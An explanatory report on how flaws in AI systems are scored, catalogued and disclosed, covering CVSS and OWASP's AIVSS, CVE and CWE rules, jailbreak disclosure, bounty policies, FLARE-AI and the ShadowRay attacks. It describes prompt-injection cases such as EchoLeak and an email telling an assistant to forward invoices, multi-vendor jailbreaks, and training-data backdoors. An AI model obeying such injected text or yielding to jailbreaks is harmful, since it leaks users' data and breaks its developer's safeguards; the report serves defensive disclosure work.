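First, CVSS has no metric for how often an attack works. A language model can respond differently to the same text, so an injection may succeed only some of the time. The nearest metric is attack complexity, which can only be low or high. Changing it to high would reduce Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 7.5, but that value is meant for attacks that need special conditions, and an attack that works one time in ten depends more on chance. Even a low success rate may not protect an organisation much. If each email has a 10% chance of working, independently of the rest, an attacker who emails 20 employees has an 88% chance of at least one success.

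The damage also depends on what the assistant can reach. The CVSS *User Guide* tells analysts to assume whatever reasonable configuration the attack requires, so every customer gets the same base score. Customers can adjust that score with optional "environmental" metrics. A company that lets Copilot search only unimportant documents could mark confidentiality as a low requirement and lower its score from 9.3 to 7.6. Adjusting for tools is harder, because an assistant that can send payments or delete files could do different kinds of damage, and each customer would have to work out the new values itself.

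Finally, the operator can replace the model. Ravia says that Copilot used OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, and a successor might be easier or harder to manipulate. CVSS has "temporal" metrics, but they cover only changes in the state of the exploit code, the availability of a fix and confidence in the report. Microsoft rated the exploit code "unproven" and listed an "official fix", which lowers the score to 8.1. This is still a high rating, although Microsoft had removed the flaw from the only copy of the service.

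### A score designed for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through tools. Huang (2026) announced the current draft, version 0.8, in March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The security company Spektion still gave 0.8 as the version in mid-2026.

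AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, B, and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

Uplift = (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (B + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They cover the agent's autonomy, tools, use of natural language as a control, awareness of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, ability to change identity, interactions with other agents and ability to modify itself. T is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if neither is true. M is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

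In one OWASP example, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift an assistant's goals until it provides inaccurate results. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98, and the AIVSS score is 7.1. When the uplift is this large, OWASP advises restricting the agent's memory, tools or autonomy instead of focusing on the technical flaw. This is sensible for prompt injection because nobody knows how to eliminate it.

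AIVSS accounts for what an agent can reach. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.5, a simple assistant whose factors total 3 would score 8.2, while an agent with many tools and a total of 8 would score 9.4. However, AIVSS has no input for the proportion of attacks that work, and unpredictable behaviour always raises the score, even where it makes an attack less reliable. The formula also has no term for the model's version, so someone has to remember to repeat the assessment after an update.

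AIVSS scores are also concentrated near the top of the scale. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, three are critical under CVSS, while under AIVSS seven are critical and the other three are high. OWASP chose these examples to illustrate serious risks and assumed no effective safeguards, but a scale that puts most serious cases in one category is little help in deciding which to fix first. OWASP also describes the CVSS score as a "risk floor", but the factor for safeguards applies to the whole sum, so the AIVSS score can fall below it. In the first example, the CVSS score is 9.4, and strong safeguards would bring the AIVSS score down to 6.6.

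OWASP acknowledges some of these limits. It warns users not to average the scores or read much into decimal places, and it calls the minimum value of M provisional. It is also working on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision-tree method that would recommend a response instead of producing another number. CISA already uses SSVC, and its entry for EchoLeak records no exploitation, an attack that could be automated, and "total" technical impact.

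For now, AIVSS is more convincing as a checklist than as a measurement. It also requires a CVSS version 4.0 score, so nobody can apply it directly to EchoLeak's record, which has only version 3.1 scores.

### A vulnerability with no known incident

Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and Aim Labs knew of none. This is probably right, but the evidence is mainly Microsoft's own statement. A victim would have had little chance of noticing the attack, because it ran through Microsoft's service and Copilot's answer could omit any mention of the email.

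Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system, but elsewhere they say that there was no evidence of real attacks and that the fix prevented harm. Aim Labs only demonstrated the attack. Anyone who compiled incident statistics from the first description would count a data theft that nobody has shown to have happened.

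An incident report for EchoLeak would have no victim, attack date or stolen data to describe, but the CVE record does not require them. If evidence emerged of a theft before May 2025, Microsoft could update the record to say that someone had exploited the flaw. The theft would need a separate entry, linked to the CVE identifier.

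## Which AI flaws the CVE Program gives an identifier

EchoLeak has a CVE record because Microsoft, which assigns identifiers for its own products, decided that it was a vulnerability. Other CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) must make the same decision about very different AI systems, and the CVE Program has been working on guidance for them since 2023. For now, they mostly rely on the program's general rules, which settle more cases than one might expect, and on a few public statements about AI.

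### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes both exploitable mistakes in code and conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". This wording matters for language models because a model can do something its developer meant to prevent even if its code is correct.

A vulnerability must have a security impact, such as giving an attacker access or making a system less available. Output that is merely wrong or embarrassing doesn't qualify. If a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree.

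Under a rule that took effect in August 2024, CNAs can't assign or refuse an identifier solely because the technology is AI. A flaw in an AI system still has to meet the other criteria, so the summary of the new rules presented at a CVE Program (2024) workshop that October, "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!", was too strong.

A CNA that can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier, so that people have a name for the "vulnerability-like" issue while they discuss it. The programme also has no way to block an assignment, so a supplier that objects can only dispute the record afterwards. The rules therefore favour assigning identifiers in doubtful cases, although the programme's statements about AI have mostly favoured withholding them.

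### What the programme has said about AI

The programme's Board discussed AI in July 2023. Its notes (CVE Program, 2023) call for public guidance and give one example of what falls outside the programme: "a model training issue is not a vulnerability". In April 2024, the Board asked for a blog post on the programme's position (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Notes*, 2024). The post was out by August, when the CVE Program's notes described it as the first in a planned series on which AI problems were in scope.

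By then, a few extra meetings about AI had grown into an informal working group, which the Board had not yet voted to create. The group thought vulnerabilities in AI tools were straightforward but found three questions harder. The first was whether poor output could ever be a vulnerability. The second was what to do when a company uses a model trained on medical conditions for business and gets bad answers. The third was how to record a version number for a service that changes at least once a day. The notes suggest treating AI services like cloud services, which have the same versioning problem.

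According to notes from the October workshop, CNAs don't assign identifiers for poor responses from a language model. Participants also discussed models that write insecure code. They noted that the same model can write both secure and insecure code, so judging it might require statistics. A model that violates a security policy could warrant an identifier, but developers generally don't specify what their models will not generate, which often leaves a CNA with no clear policy to check against.

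In December 2024, a Board member warned that outside organisations might define the programme's scope for AI if the programme didn't do so itself (CVE Program, 2024). The working group brought a draft playbook to the Board on 1 October 2025. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) describe it as a guide for organisations that release products containing AI. It is meant to clarify when problems such as prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files should get identifiers. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications that use AI models, not in the models themselves. The Board discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and the need to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits.

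The CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook since. The detailed notes from its July 2026 forum on AI don't mention the playbook.

### The case for blaming the application

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest public argument for the working group's position. It isn't entirely independent of the group, because Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA helped present the group's progress at the 2024 workshop.

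A model is a file of numbers that does nothing until a framework loads it and an application sends it input. NVIDIA compares it to a database attacked through SQL injection. The database correctly runs the query it receives, and the fault lies with the application that let an outsider write part of the query. Before giving a model an identifier, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the identifier would help users of this particular model fix something, instead of restating an attack that works on all models.

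NVIDIA answers no to both questions in almost every case, including attacks that copy a model through its outputs, recover its training data or use altered inputs to make it produce wrong results. Proofpoint's email filter fits this view well, because customers could fix the problem by removing the header that exposed the filter's scores.

NVIDIA argues persuasively that the maker of an application should act, because it can hide scores, remove a tool or limit what the model can read, whereas nobody can patch a model against every hostile input. But NVIDIA's test for which flaws should get a CVE identifier is stricter than the CVE Program's rules. NVIDIA says the identifiers are for "discrete, fixable weaknesses", while under the rules CNAs should assign them whether or not a fix is available. The rules also don't require a flaw to be unique to one product, and they include a procedure for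 shared flaws.

A chat model that an attacker has manipulated is also less clearly working as designed than a database that runs a valid query. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, so a model that complies with one has failed at part of its intended function.

### Four examples

The table applies the rules and the programme's statements to four flaws. The results are likely outcomes, since each CNA uses its own judgement.

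| Flaw | Product the record would name | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe loading of a model file | The library or application that loads it | Identifier |
| Prompt injection that reaches a tool | The application that gives the model the tool | Identifier |
| Poisoned training set | The model trained on it | Identifier possible |
| Jailbreak that only yields forbidden text | The model or chatbot, if any | Usually no identifier |

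**Unsafe loading of a model file.** Some model files can contain instructions as well as numbers. Python's "pickle" format, for example, stores an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it, and those steps can include running a command. Anyone who loads a stranger's pickle file may therefore run the stranger's program. React2Shell had the same type of weakness. Both flaws get identifiers because they let an attacker take control of a machine through a product that its owner can change.

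The CVE record covers the software that loads a malicious file, not the file itself, because CNAs must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. CNAs should count an insecure default setting in the software as a vulnerability, but they generally shouldn't count a risk that arises only after a user changes a well-documented setting.

**Prompt injection that reaches a tool.** Suppose an assistant can read a user's email and send messages. An outsider sends an email instructing the assistant to forward the user's invoices, and the assistant obeys. The security impact is clear because the outsider now has private documents, as in EchoLeak. If the user had typed the same request, there would be no vulnerability, because users are allowed to forward their own invoices.

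The number of identifiers is less clear if ten assistants use the same model and all have this flaw. The current rules keep the test by which Spring and colleagues arrived at a single identifier for gradient descent. Products share one identifier if there is no secure way to use the functionality; otherwise, each vulnerable product gets its own. Prompt injection seems different from gradient descent because, although nobody can make a model ignore every injected instruction, an application can ask the user to approve each message before sending it, or do without the tool. The ten assistants would therefore probably get ten identifiers. CNAs should also assign separate identifiers when they are unsure whether a secure way exists.

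**Poisoned training set.** An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data may be able to plant a backdoor. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular sticker on a road sign, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. NVIDIA accepts this as the only case in which a model itself may warrant a CVE identifier, because the backdoor is reproducible and is contained in a specific file.

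Under the rules, CNAs "may" count a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to become malicious, but they don't have to. The Board's 2023 remark about training seems to conflict with this, although it may have referred to ordinary bad training and not to sabotage. A record for a sabotaged model would be useful because users could check whether they had the affected file and replace it. The CNA would still need reasonable evidence, which is hard to get if nobody knows what triggers the malicious behavior. A model that a company has only used internally generally shouldn't get an identifier, because the list is for products that have been publicly available.

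Some jailbreaks only make a chatbot produce forbidden text, such as instructions for making a weapon. The user hasn't gained access to anyone's data or interrupted the service, so the flaw could qualify for a CVE identifier only as a violation of a security policy. It is debatable whether a developer's rules about what a model may say count as one, because they are usually meant to prevent harm in the outside world, not to protect the system.

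Under another rule, CNAs shouldn't treat evading detection as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. This rule seems to cover a jailbreak that gets past a safety filter. NVIDIA blames the application for not detecting such prompts, but under this rule that failure usually isn't a vulnerability either. A company that advertised a filter for one particular jailbreak could be an exception. A developer could also declare a jailbreak to be a vulnerability in its own model, and other CNAs should then agree. Without such a claim or declaration, even a repeatable and dangerous jailbreak may not qualify for the CVE list.

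### Weakness types written for AI

A CWE entry doesn't need a product or an owner. Cisco, which helps lead the CWE AI Working Group, reports that the first new entry for AI appeared in the catalogue's July 2024 release. CWE-1426 covers products that don't properly check a generative model's output. For example, an application has this weakness if it uses a model to write a database query and runs the query unchecked.

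CWE-1427, added later in 2024, covers products that build prompts from outside text in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that text from the developer's instructions. Both entries place the error in the product around the model, which matches the draft playbook's position.

The July release also revised CWE-1039, an older entry for recognition systems that don't detect or handle maliciously altered inputs. This entry is the closest match to the flaw in CERT/CC's 2020 note. The editors added AI examples to other old entries too. The entry for command injection now shows how an attacker can use a model's output to run commands, and the entries for SQL injection, code injection and path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) list real vulnerabilities in AI products. The editors evidently think that many AI flaws are types of error already known from other software.

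People propose new entries through a GitHub repository. The working group, whose members come from industry and government, discusses whether each proposal describes a weakness within the catalogue's scope. If it does, the proposal becomes an entry in CWE's standard format, with a description, possible consequences and examples, and appears in a later release.

A new CWE entry is useful only if CNAs choose it. CWE-1427 was available when Microsoft published the record for EchoLeak, and it describes the flaw better than CWE-77 or CWE-74, the two types the record has had. Anyone who searches for prompt injections under CWE-1427 will miss one of the best-known examples.

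### How many CVE records concern AI

Weakness types are therefore a poor way to count AI vulnerabilities. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), a paper presented at the AI and security workshop AISec, used language models to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 into three categories. One agent proposed an answer and another checked it, an approach called "actor-critic".

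| Category | What it covers | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-AI | Everything else | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| AI Supply Chain | Traditional vulnerabilities in software used for AI | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | Attacks that exploit how AI itself works | 0.52% | 670 |

Two-thirds of the AI-related records were therefore ordinary software flaws. This agrees with the working group's view that most problems lie outside the model, but it is weak evidence for that view. If CNAs rarely assign identifiers to flaws in models, few such flaws will appear on the list, even if they are common.

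Classification accuracy matters a great deal when the categories are so small. If the agents wrongly labelled just 0.5% of the non-AI records as adversarial, they would add about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the whole category contains. Maugeri's abstract describes the critic but gives no error rate or comparison with human labels. A critic can catch careless mistakes, but it may share the first agent's misunderstandings. In a separate project presented at the July 2026 forum, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University found that language models were better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing its exact CWE type, often picking the wrong type within the right family. Maugeri's agents had to make similarly fine distinctions when they sorted the adversarial records by NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

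Maugeri found more adversarial records from 2024 onwards, but several of NIST's categories were still underrepresented. He asks researchers to cover those categories and CNAs to write more detailed records. He also suggests that future studies use the full security advisories, because many CVE descriptions lack detail. EchoLeak's, for example, is a single sentence about "Ai command injection". More research may not fill all the gaps, because attacks that extract a model's training data will rarely get their own records if CNAs follow NVIDIA's reasoning.

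### Flaws in AI and flaws found by AI

The phrase "AI vulnerability" can also mean a flaw that an AI system found. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser, that flaw gets an ordinary CVE record for the browser. Such discoveries have dominated the CVE Program's discussions in 2026. The July forum was mainly about the growing number of reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Flaws in AI systems came up only briefly, when some participants mentioned prompt attacks, data leaks and immature AI libraries in a survey.

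On 29 October 2025, four weeks after the AI Working Group presented its playbook, the Board also sent it the problem of low-quality vulnerability reports, including those written with AI (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). The extra work may help explain why the playbook has been slow to appear.

AI has a large effect on the discovery of software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) estimates that these companies more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology companies, which had no access, an increase of about 36 per company each month. Anthropic chose the companies rather than assigning access at random, and the figures count only the vulnerabilities that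 companies published, not all those they found. Still, the increase far exceeds the few hundred adversarial records that Maugeri counted over five years.

CVE records don't reliably show whether AI found a flaw. The description must not credit a person or a tool, and the separate credits field is optional. A headline about a surge in "AI vulnerabilities" may therefore not be evidence that AI systems have become less secure.

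Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) quotes Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA as saying that AI companies "should be better represented" in the programme, and an ENISA official said he would welcome them as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). A developer that becomes a CNA for its own products can assign identifiers to flaws in its chatbot, programming tools or released models. This scope doesn't cover another company's assistant merely because it uses the developer's model. To assign identifiers to flaws that its models find in other people's software, the developer would need a researcher's scope, which the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* offers for an initial six months. Participants must provide reproducible evidence and have people validate their findings. If the supplier is a CNA, they must leave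 the assignment to it. Otherwise, they can publish a record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. Neither kind of scope changes the definition of a vulnerability, so a developer that becomes a CNA still has to decide whether a jailbreak of its own model counts as one.

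## Flaws in the model itself and proposals to report them outside CVE

Someone who discovers a jailbreak needs a place to report it, whether or not it belongs on the CVE list. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published the note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. Both jailbreaks worked on chatbots from several companies with almost no change in wording. The note lists eight services affected by the first, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and seven affected by the second. Either jailbreak could get a chatbot to help with subjects such as weapons, drugs, phishing and malware.

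### One note, eight services

A CVE record has to name a product, and this case involved eight, each from a different company. CERT/CC blamed a "systemic weakness" but didn't identify any code that the services shared. Responsibility can be unclear even for a single service. Microsoft's Copilot assistants have used OpenAI's models, so Microsoft could add its own filters but might need OpenAI to change the model.

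The note gives no version for any of the services. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), published that January, at least names one model. Even a model's name may not be enough. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues point out in *FLARE-AI* (2026) that Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and that people reach it through Anthropic's website or API, or through other companies' products. Developers told them that fixing a flaw requires these details, but most reporting forms have a dedicated field only for the model's name.

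The companies' responses are also hard to interpret. CERT/CC notified five of them on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, only 17 days before publication. Microsoft doesn't appear in the list of responses. Only DeepSeek had a published statement, which called the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in its architecture. CERT/CC marked DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although the same note lists it among the affected services. The other six companies are marked "unknown". The note also says that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but a reader can't tell which chatbots were repaired.

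The fields for CVE identifiers and a CVSS score are empty in the CERT Coordination Center's machine-readable version of the note. CERT/CC described the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own", but thought the number of affected services increased the risk.

The note also doesn't include the jailbreaks' success rates. Like a prompt injection, a jailbreak may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a developer may reduce its success rate without bringing it to zero.

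### How many attempts it takes to check a repair

Suppose a jailbreak used to work in 5% of attempts, and the developer claims to have cut this to 1%. A tester tries it 20 times on the new version and never succeeds. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because 20 attempts in a row would also have failed on the old version 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

The tester needs a rule for accepting the repair, such as "no more than *c* successes in *n* attempts". If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that the repair passes is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for every *k* from 0 to *c*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed.

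| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance that a model still at 5% passes | Chance that a model at 1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 36% | 82% |
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 96% |

With 59 attempts, the tester will rarely accept a failed repair but will reject a successful one almost half the time. Keeping both error rates below 5% requires at least 181 attempts.

This assumes somebody measured the old rate. If nobody did, the tester has to estimate both rates, and needs about 285 attempts on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By then the old version may be gone. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) notes that users of hosted models can't reproduce a problem after the supplier has dealt with it.

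The test also covers only one wording. A developer could block that wording and leave a close paraphrase working, so a careful tester would also try variations. A 1% success rate may still be too high, since an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Somebody has to decide how low the rate must be for the flaw to count as fixed, which is rarely necessary for a flaw like React2Shell.

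### What AI companies accept

DeepSeek's reply was fairly typical of how AI companies treat jailbreaks. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They looked for disclosure policies on company websites, on bug bounty platforms and in security.txt files, where website owners explain how to report flaws. They sorted the policies' statements about AI by topic and used archived copies to trace changes up to August 2025.

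Piao and colleagues found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Among companies that supply models, about half mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and only 8% had no reporting channel. A poster for the USENIX Security 2026 version of the paper repeats the headline figures.

The 18% differs from the share of companies that would accept a report about AI, because some policies mention AI only to exclude it, and some companies act on AI reports even though their policies don't mention them. For example, Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code, although its policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities.

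The policies that mention AI mostly accept reports of familiar security failures, but are much less consistent about reports of problems with a model's output. The table shows how many times they placed some common problems in or out of scope.

| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
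| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, so percentages would look more precise than they are. But the pattern is similar to the CVE Program's rules, under which a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text usually gets no identifier.

Companies gave several reasons for their exclusions. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Five companies, including Meta, objected to problems they couldn't reproduce consistently. OpenAI said that model safety issues "cannot be fixed directly". Google and OpenAI are probably right that no single patch will end jailbreaking. Companies therefore have reason not to promise a repair by a deadline, but they should still accept the information. Eight companies, including OpenAI,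 direct such reports to a separate form or address, without offering a reward.

Researchers also risk being sued, because testing a jailbreak often means breaking a service's terms of use. Two-thirds of the policies that mention AI contain a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, compared with 18% of the other policies. Payment is less of an obstacle for the problems that companies accept. Of 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities, 20 pay on the same scale as for other flaws, nine generally pay more and four pay less.

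Piao and colleagues compared the policies with reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents linked to the companies in their study, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overrepresents incidents that make good stories. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least monitor safety problems and give people a dedicated way to report them, though they don't conclude that bounties should cover everything in the database.

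### Judging a model by its own documentation

Cattell and colleagues propose a process for these reports, called coordinated flaw disclosure. They count any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope as a flaw. The developer would publish both in a model card, a document that describes a model and its uses.

The statement of intent would include measurable claims where possible. One example is a claim that a malware detector wrongly flags at most one harmless file in 1,000 and misses at most one malicious file in ten. Under that claim, a single missed file is an expected error, but a simple method for hiding any malicious file would be a flaw, because it makes the claim false for anyone facing an attacker who uses it. The scope section would list problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year.

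A reporter would submit one or more inputs with the model's outputs, and argue that these examples contradict the model card. The developer would first check whether the examples support the argument, then decide whether the behaviour is in scope. It could reject the report on either ground, or because the examples are a biased sample. The reporter could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data from the developer. Accepted flaws would become "Common Flaws and Exposures", a name deliberately similar to CVE.

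Much of this comes from software security, where bug bounties already have scope documents, and the CVE Program and the bounty platforms have procedures for disputes. Cattell and colleagues would judge each model by its own model card, whereas the CVE Program applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product. They also insist that the developer shouldn't have the final word on whether a flaw exists, and acknowledge that this differs significantly from how suppliers assign identifiers to their own products.

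They would also keep the examples from each accepted report and automatically rerun them on later versions, because a flaw can return when a developer retrains a model. Software developers do something similar when they keep a test for every bug they have fixed. Automation makes 181 attempts easy to run, but the results would need careful interpretation because a model that stayed at a 1% success rate would fail about two of 52 weekly tests by chance.

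One weakness is that developers write the cards. One of the sample scope statements describes a language model "with no protections" and excludes prompt injection, which is honest but leaves little to report. By this standard, the jailbreaks in CERT/CC's note could count as flaws in seven chatbots but not in an eighth whose maker had promised less. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by bringing a use that the card doesn't mention into scope if enough people use the model that way. They don't set the threshold, and a company with a sparse card would have reason to argue for a high one.

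### A trial with 200 reports

The process had a large trial in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and in WildGuard, a separate model meant to block harmful requests and answers. The organisers had deliberately written a model card with claims that no model could meet. Participants submitted 200 reports in two days and won $7,400.

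The reviewers, mostly from the Allen Institute and a safety organisation, UL Research Institutes, compared each report to a small scientific paper that needed peer review. They returned most reports at the first stage, most often because the participant had shown only one example of a known kind of failure, which might be an expected error, rather than a systematic flaw.

Experienced security researchers found this frustrating, because one working example is normally enough to prove a software vulnerability. The reviewers responded by offering $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a general failure. The $50 reward attracted so many jailbreaks that the reviewers stopped offering it for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer objected at first, but learned to demonstrate systematic failures and left with $2,350.

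The reviewers also found that part of the problem lay outside both models. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the event's software prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of refusing automatically. This retry made jailbreaks easier, and participants couldn't see it. A record that attributed the problem to OLMo alone would have misled anyone who used the model with a stricter filter, so McGregor and colleagues want developers to document the whole system.

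The logs recorded every prompt and response, so participants couldn't submit the model's failures and hide its successes. This safeguard is useful, but it requires testing on a controlled platform. Someone who discovers a jailbreak at home could send a developer ten alarming answers without mentioning 500 refusals.

### One form for many recipients

A panel can decide whether a report is valid, but it doesn't ensure that every affected developer receives it. Longpre and colleagues focus on this problem in FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system. The system builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal by many of the same researchers for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI.

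The study compared 12 existing forms and schemes and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms had from seven fields (OpenAI's bug bounty) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS). Only three allowed anonymous reports. Only CERT/CC's and Google's had a field for whether the flaw was already public, which recipients said they needed to know to set priorities. Researchers who had found a flaw in several companies' models often had to fill in several forms with much the same information.

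FLARE-AI's definition of a flaw closely follows the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, except that the violated policy can concern safety or "other undesirable effects" of using the system, as well as security. This broader definition covers jailbreaks and harmful output, and excludes very little.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question stops the normal process and brings up guidance on where to report, because it may be illegal even to possess or send the evidence. The other two answers determine which of four types the report falls under.

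| | Could be used maliciously | No malicious use expected |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has occurred** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The reporter then sees only the questions relevant to that type. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30. The fields include the affected system, the kind of flaw, its effects and the policies it may violate. Longpre and colleagues adapted the kinds of flaw from OWASP's lists of common AI security problems, and used a scheme for harms from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies.

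FLARE-AI produces a file that other organisations' software can read. Reporters can download it or choose developers, coordinators and databases to receive it. The system suggests recipients based on the models named in the report. The two people who found the 2025 jailbreaks relied on CERT/CC, which notified the companies over a period of more than a month. With FLARE-AI, they could have sent the same report to every company on the same day.

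Coordinators such as CERT/CC already pass reports to several suppliers, so this part extends software practice. FLARE-AI doesn't determine whether a reported flaw is real, and it keeps no central store of reports. Attackers therefore can't break into such a store to learn about unpatched flaws, but two people may report the same jailbreak without anyone noticing unless a recipient compares the reports. Several organisations have agreed to receive reports, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. Their evidence so far comes from sessions in which researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found.

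### The case against a wider category

Critics can reasonably object that "flaw" includes problems with no attacker and no agreed test. McGregor and colleagues cite two cases in which lawyers filed court documents containing precedents that a language model had invented. This harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts, but nobody attacked anything. It's unclear whether each case revealed a flaw or was just an error within the model's usual error rate. Whether output is harmful is also partly a matter of judgement. The reviewers at DEF CON found that the same answer could be harmless or dangerous depending on why the user wanted it, and that some material was taboo in one culture and celebrated in another.

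A wider category would also bring more reports to reviewers who already can't keep up. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a paper on filtering out false vulnerability reports, the open-source project curl closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. HackerOne, a bounty platform, paused its Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026 for similar reasons. Both programmes covered ordinary software, where reviewers at least agree on what a vulnerability is.

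Since there is no standard, Cattell and colleagues propose judging flaws against the model card. By their definition, an invented precedent is a flaw if the developer claimed that the model was reliable for legal research, and probably not if the card warned against that use. They expect developers and reporters to settle most cases without the panel. The DEF CON trial supports using the card as the standard, since participants learned to argue from it, but the reviewers managed 200 reports only by giving participants a great deal of personal help. McGregor and colleagues suggest filtering submissions by each person's record of good reports, as bounty platforms do.

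Longpre and colleagues respond that a narrow definition excludes important reports from the start, and that confusion about where to send jailbreaks is one reason people post them on social media. They would accept every report and use the opening questions to sort them. This should help recipients direct a report to the right team, but it doesn't remove false reports. Sending reports to several companies also multiplies the work. If 100 reports each went to seven developers and only 5% were valid, as at curl, the developers would carry out 700 reviews to learn about five flaws. FLARE-AI's anonymous option also makes it harder to filter reports by the sender's reputation.

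The objection is therefore stronger against an open channel than against the category. Developers can ask for better evidence and still accept reports of jailbreaks. Cattell and colleagues would accept a report with a single example, but after the trial it seems wiser to ask reporters for the exact model and date, the number of attempts and the number of successes. An honest reporter can easily supply these details, and the developer can use them to compare success rates before and after a repair.

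## ShadowRay: one attack traced through CVE, MITRE ATLAS and the AI incident databases

Most reports of flaws in models come from people who went looking for them. Attacks on working AI systems are harder to document because victims may not notice them or may keep quiet. In March 2024, the security company Oligo Security reported that attackers had taken over servers running Ray, a framework that spreads AI work across many machines. The flaw they used already had a CVE record, but Ray's maker denied that it was a flaw. Oligo's name for it, ShadowRay, now refers to both the flaw and the attacks.

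### A feature that runs whatever it receives

Ray divides large jobs, such as training a model, among the machines of a cluster. Programmers send programs to the cluster through an interface called the Jobs API, which runs them. The Jobs API didn't check who had sent a program, so anyone who could reach it over a network could run code on the cluster, which also held models, data and passwords.

In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale, which maintains it. According to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, Anyscale fixed four of them in version 2.8.1 and disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run code, and its documentation told users that security and isolation "must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster", for example with a firewall.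 It accepted that Ray should eventually have an authorisation feature, but postponed adding one because the work was complicated and could break existing installations.

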